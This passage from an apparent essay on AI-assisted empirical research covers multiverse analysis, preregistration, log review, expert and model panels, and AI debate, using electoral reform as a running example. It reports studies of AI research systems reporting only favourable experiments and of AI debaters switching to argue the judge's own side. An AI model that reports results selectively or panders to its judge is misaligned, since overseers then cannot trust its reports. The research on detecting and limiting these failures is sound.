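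In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) divide the work among agents for this reason. One agent lists the choices an analyst could make. A second rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and fixes the method of statistical inference before any alternative estimate exists. A third writes the code and a fourth reviews it, so no agent checks its own work.

Researchers who use a model to produce data, for instance to label thousands of parliamentary speeches as for or against electoral reform, can try prompts until the labels give the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that they commit to the whole procedure, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so that they can't tune the prompt to that model. This protection is partial. With four of the six models released after the paper's own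 preregistration, at least one configuration still amounted to p-hacking.

A rule can also be bad from the start. The one above, for instance, does not account for blank ballots, however faithfully the team follows it.

### Running many analyses and reporting the spread

Bertran and colleagues found that AI analysts with the same data often reach opposite conclusions, so a single run doesn't show how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. The remedy is to run many analyses and publish all the estimates. In a pilot study by Gao and Xiao, 150 agents independently tested six hypotheses about trading in a large investment fund. The agents disagreed about whether trading volume had grown, though neither side had made a mistake. Those that measured it in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%.

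The runs have to stay independent, because researchers who saw only the final reports could easily mistake imitation among the agents for agreement about the evidence. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. Seeing the five top-rated reports sharply reduced the spread within some groups of methods, but mostly because the agents imitated those reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

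Even 150 independent runs can miss a defensible option. Every agent in the pilot fitted a trend line, and none tried an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of human teams had used on a similar task. Gao and Xiao therefore have one agent list the options rather than relying on repeated runs to find them all. The list can still be incomplete, so it helps to have people and models from several companies add to it. The median cost is $56 per paper, so researchers can afford to repeat the exercise.

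*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied a similar method to 324 finance papers. On average, 68% of the defensible specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. In 16% of the papers that claimed an effect, a single choice decided whether the claim held.

The 25% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the claims are false, because a real effect can lose its statistical significance when an option adds noise. The agents also had to rebuild most of the data and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Claims whose main estimates were reproduced had an average of 41% of specifications supporting them, compared with 14% for the rest, so some of the apparent fragility may come from imperfect reconstruction. The spread is most useful for locating a disagreement. If the effect of PR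 on turnout depends on whether the analysis includes uncontested races, readers know which choice to argue about.

### Opening the code and logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used a language model to check two systems that automate AI research for faults such as reporting only the most favourable experiments. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, barely better than chance. It was right 74% of the time when it also saw the code and the logs of what each system had done.

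Code and logs mostly help in checking the implemented and documented parts of Rainey's standard. In Gao and Xiao's assessments of ten management papers, the reviewing agent found a procedure that another agent had wrongly labelled a randomisation test, and a placebo test contaminated by the real effect. Both would have produced plausible numbers. Rainey estimates that a typical project has 500 to 2,500 lines of code, so few human readers would check all of it.

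The owner of a log chooses what to release, so someone could run an analysis privately ten times, then publish a complete and accurate log of the eleventh run. A timestamped plan makes this harder, and a log kept by a journal or another third party makes it harder still.

### What agreement among experts can show

Researchers mostly rely on experts to judge whether a comparison is credible or a question matters. In a blind panel, the experts don't know who or what produced the work, and they rate it before seeing anyone else's ratings. This helps protect the ratings from the influence of an author's reputation or a forceful panelist. Before trusting the panel, though, we need to know how much such experts agree.

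The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares the experts' scores on 45 papers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which was given the same papers and rubric in a single prompt. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 when two raters put the papers in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

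| Criterion | Between two experts | Between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 |

The last column makes the model look better than it should, because averaging the experts' scores removes some of their individual noise. Correcting for this lowers the model's agreement on overall quality to 0.44, practically the same as the 0.43 between two experts. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the agreement between experts runs from 0.13 to 0.66. The test also wasn't blind, since the prompt had to tell the model to ignore the authors' identities and reputations.

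The model's use of the scale was less like an expert's. It scored papers 6.4 points higher on average and gave very good and very bad papers scores closer to the middle. The ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was only 0.34 between the model and the experts' average, compared with 0.57 between experts. GPT-5 Pro could therefore serve as an additional rater, but its scores would be less useful to an editor looking for the few outstanding papers than the rank correlations suggest.

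The low agreement between experts is also a problem for human panels. Suppose that one of two papers really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)².

If they agree on 58% of pairs, q is 0.7, because 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A majority of three such experts is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%.

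This rises to about 84% with five experts and about 90% with nine. Agreement of 50% implies that q is 0.5, which means the experts' judgments are no more accurate than chance, and adding more experts doesn't help. The people who graded research questions in SnyderBench did not agree consistently, and may have been close to this case.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for the Unjournal results. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, a rank correlation of 0.43 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of pairs. That implies a q of about 0.77, so a majority of three would be right about 87% of the time. On open science, where the experts' rankings were unrelated, a larger panel would not improve accuracy.

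### When experts share a bias

These calculations assume that experts make their mistakes independently and are right more often than wrong. We can't verify the second assumption from agreement alone, because a q of 0.3 produces the same 58% agreement as a q of 0.7.

Suppose that experts have no ability to recognise the better paper. In 16% of pairs they all choose the better-written one, and in the rest they guess. If good writing is unrelated to quality, each expert is right half the time. But two experts still agree on

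0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 58%

of pairs. Anyone who assumed independence would conclude that a majority of three was right 78.4% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, and it would remain 50% for a panel of 300.

Panels of language models are especially prone to this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is approximately

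n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is only 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so no number of similar judges would provide more than about 2.6 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Comparable human panels provided between four and six independent votes, although Kohli had to assume that the human annotators were interchangeable.

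People can lose their independence by working from the same AI output. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small feasibility study in which four people who used the same AI-written critique gave a conference submission scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. One submission is little evidence, and the closer scores don't show that the panel was more accurate.

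A panel on electoral reform should include scholars who disagree about PR, so that its members are less likely to make the same mistake. The organiser can also mix in some studies with planted flaws. The right answer is known for those studies, so they can be used to estimate q directly, without relying on agreement.

### AI critics and debaters

An AI critique can be more useful than an AI score, because readers can check each objection. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. But GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often (86.2% against 92.3%), and the AI reviews were limited to five criticisms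 each, which may have kept out weaker ones.

A panel of AI reviewers is less impressive than a single one because AI reviewers repeat each other more than human reviewers do. Pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers. Together, three AI reviewers raised fewer than half of the human reviewers' points. The reviewed papers came from the natural and health sciences, and even in these fields, two scientists agreed on how significant a criticism was only 60% of the time. Objections to a theory of political representation would probably be harder to rate.

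In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Supporters expect lies to be easier to expose than to defend. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 with human judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream science. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. When judges instead heard a single AI adviser, assigned at random to the right or the wrong answer, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate was particularly good at preventing people from abandoning a correct answer. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of sessions with a debate and 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

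Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison with unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after they heard a single adviser. But guessing would give 50%, and the percentages imply 92 judges, too few to distinguish 57.6% reliably from guessing. Combining judges' votes raised the accuracy of groups to 62.5%, while letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help. Debate made some language-model judges more accurate and others less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites earlier research in which debate became less reliable as the system under supervision grew stronger.

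All these questions had answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) instead used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, so it could study persuasion but not accuracy. When debaters learned that the judge's views conflicted with their own, they often chose to argue the judge's side. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker usually had an advantage. The judge, a language model, picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. This suggests that its existing views strongly influenced its decisions.

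The models were also more persuasive when defending positions they already favoured. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On a moral question, though, the debaters and the judge may just share views common in their training text. A debate about PR is therefore better for finding overlooked objections than for choosing a winner. One debater might mention the spoiled ballots that the other left out, and a person can then check the figure. If a judge changes sides after a debate about equality and choice, the argument was persuasive, but the judge's new view may be no better than the old one.

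### A protocol for proportional representation

Suppose a country whose towns use plurality voting is considering party lists like those in France and wants to use the French evidence. A team could combine the checks as follows.

| Step | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the aims of the reform and how many lost votes would be acceptable for each additional woman elected | People only |
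| 2 | Decide whether a blank ballot counts as participation | People only |
| 3 | List rival explanations for a jump in turnout at the threshold, and the defensible choices of data and method | AI models from several companies, with additions by people |
| 4 | Judge which comparisons are credible, and fix the decision rule before anyone sees an estimate | People only, for now |
| 5 | Recover planted effects of +1, 0 and −1 point from simulated turnout | AI |
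| 6 | Repeat the test in the words of a supporter, an opponent and a neutral analyst, with paraphrases as a baseline | AI |
| 7 | Run every analysis on the list and report all the estimates, with contested and uncontested races separate | AI |
| 8 | Write new code from the plan with another company's model, compare the results, and publish the code and logs | AI |
| 9 | Rate the study's credibility and its relevance to this country, blind and before any discussion | People only, for now |
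| 10 | Debate adoption with the order of speakers balanced and the judges' views hidden from the debaters | AI debaters, human judges |
| 11 | Decide whether to adopt the reform | People only |
| 12 | Publish forecasts of turnout and blank ballots, and set a date for reviewing the reform | AI forecasts, people set the date |

People judge credibility themselves because current models have not been shown to do it reliably. Testing models on work with planted flaws would show whether that changes. People also set the aims and decide whether to adopt the rules because they will have to live under them, however capable the models become.

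If the agent fails to recover the planted effects, or its estimate shifts toward what the asker wants, the team should fix the problem before using the real turnout figures. If the experts disagree, the team can still proceed, but it should publish their separate ratings and reasons, since an average could hide a dispute over whether French villages resemble the country's own towns.

The same goes for the estimates. Suppose turnout rises by one point in contested races and falls by two in uncontested ones. If a third of the country's voters live in towns with uncontested races, the average effect is zero. A report of "no effect on turnout" would be correct on average, but it would hide an option legislators might prefer, introducing the lists only in towns where at least two parties are likely to stand.
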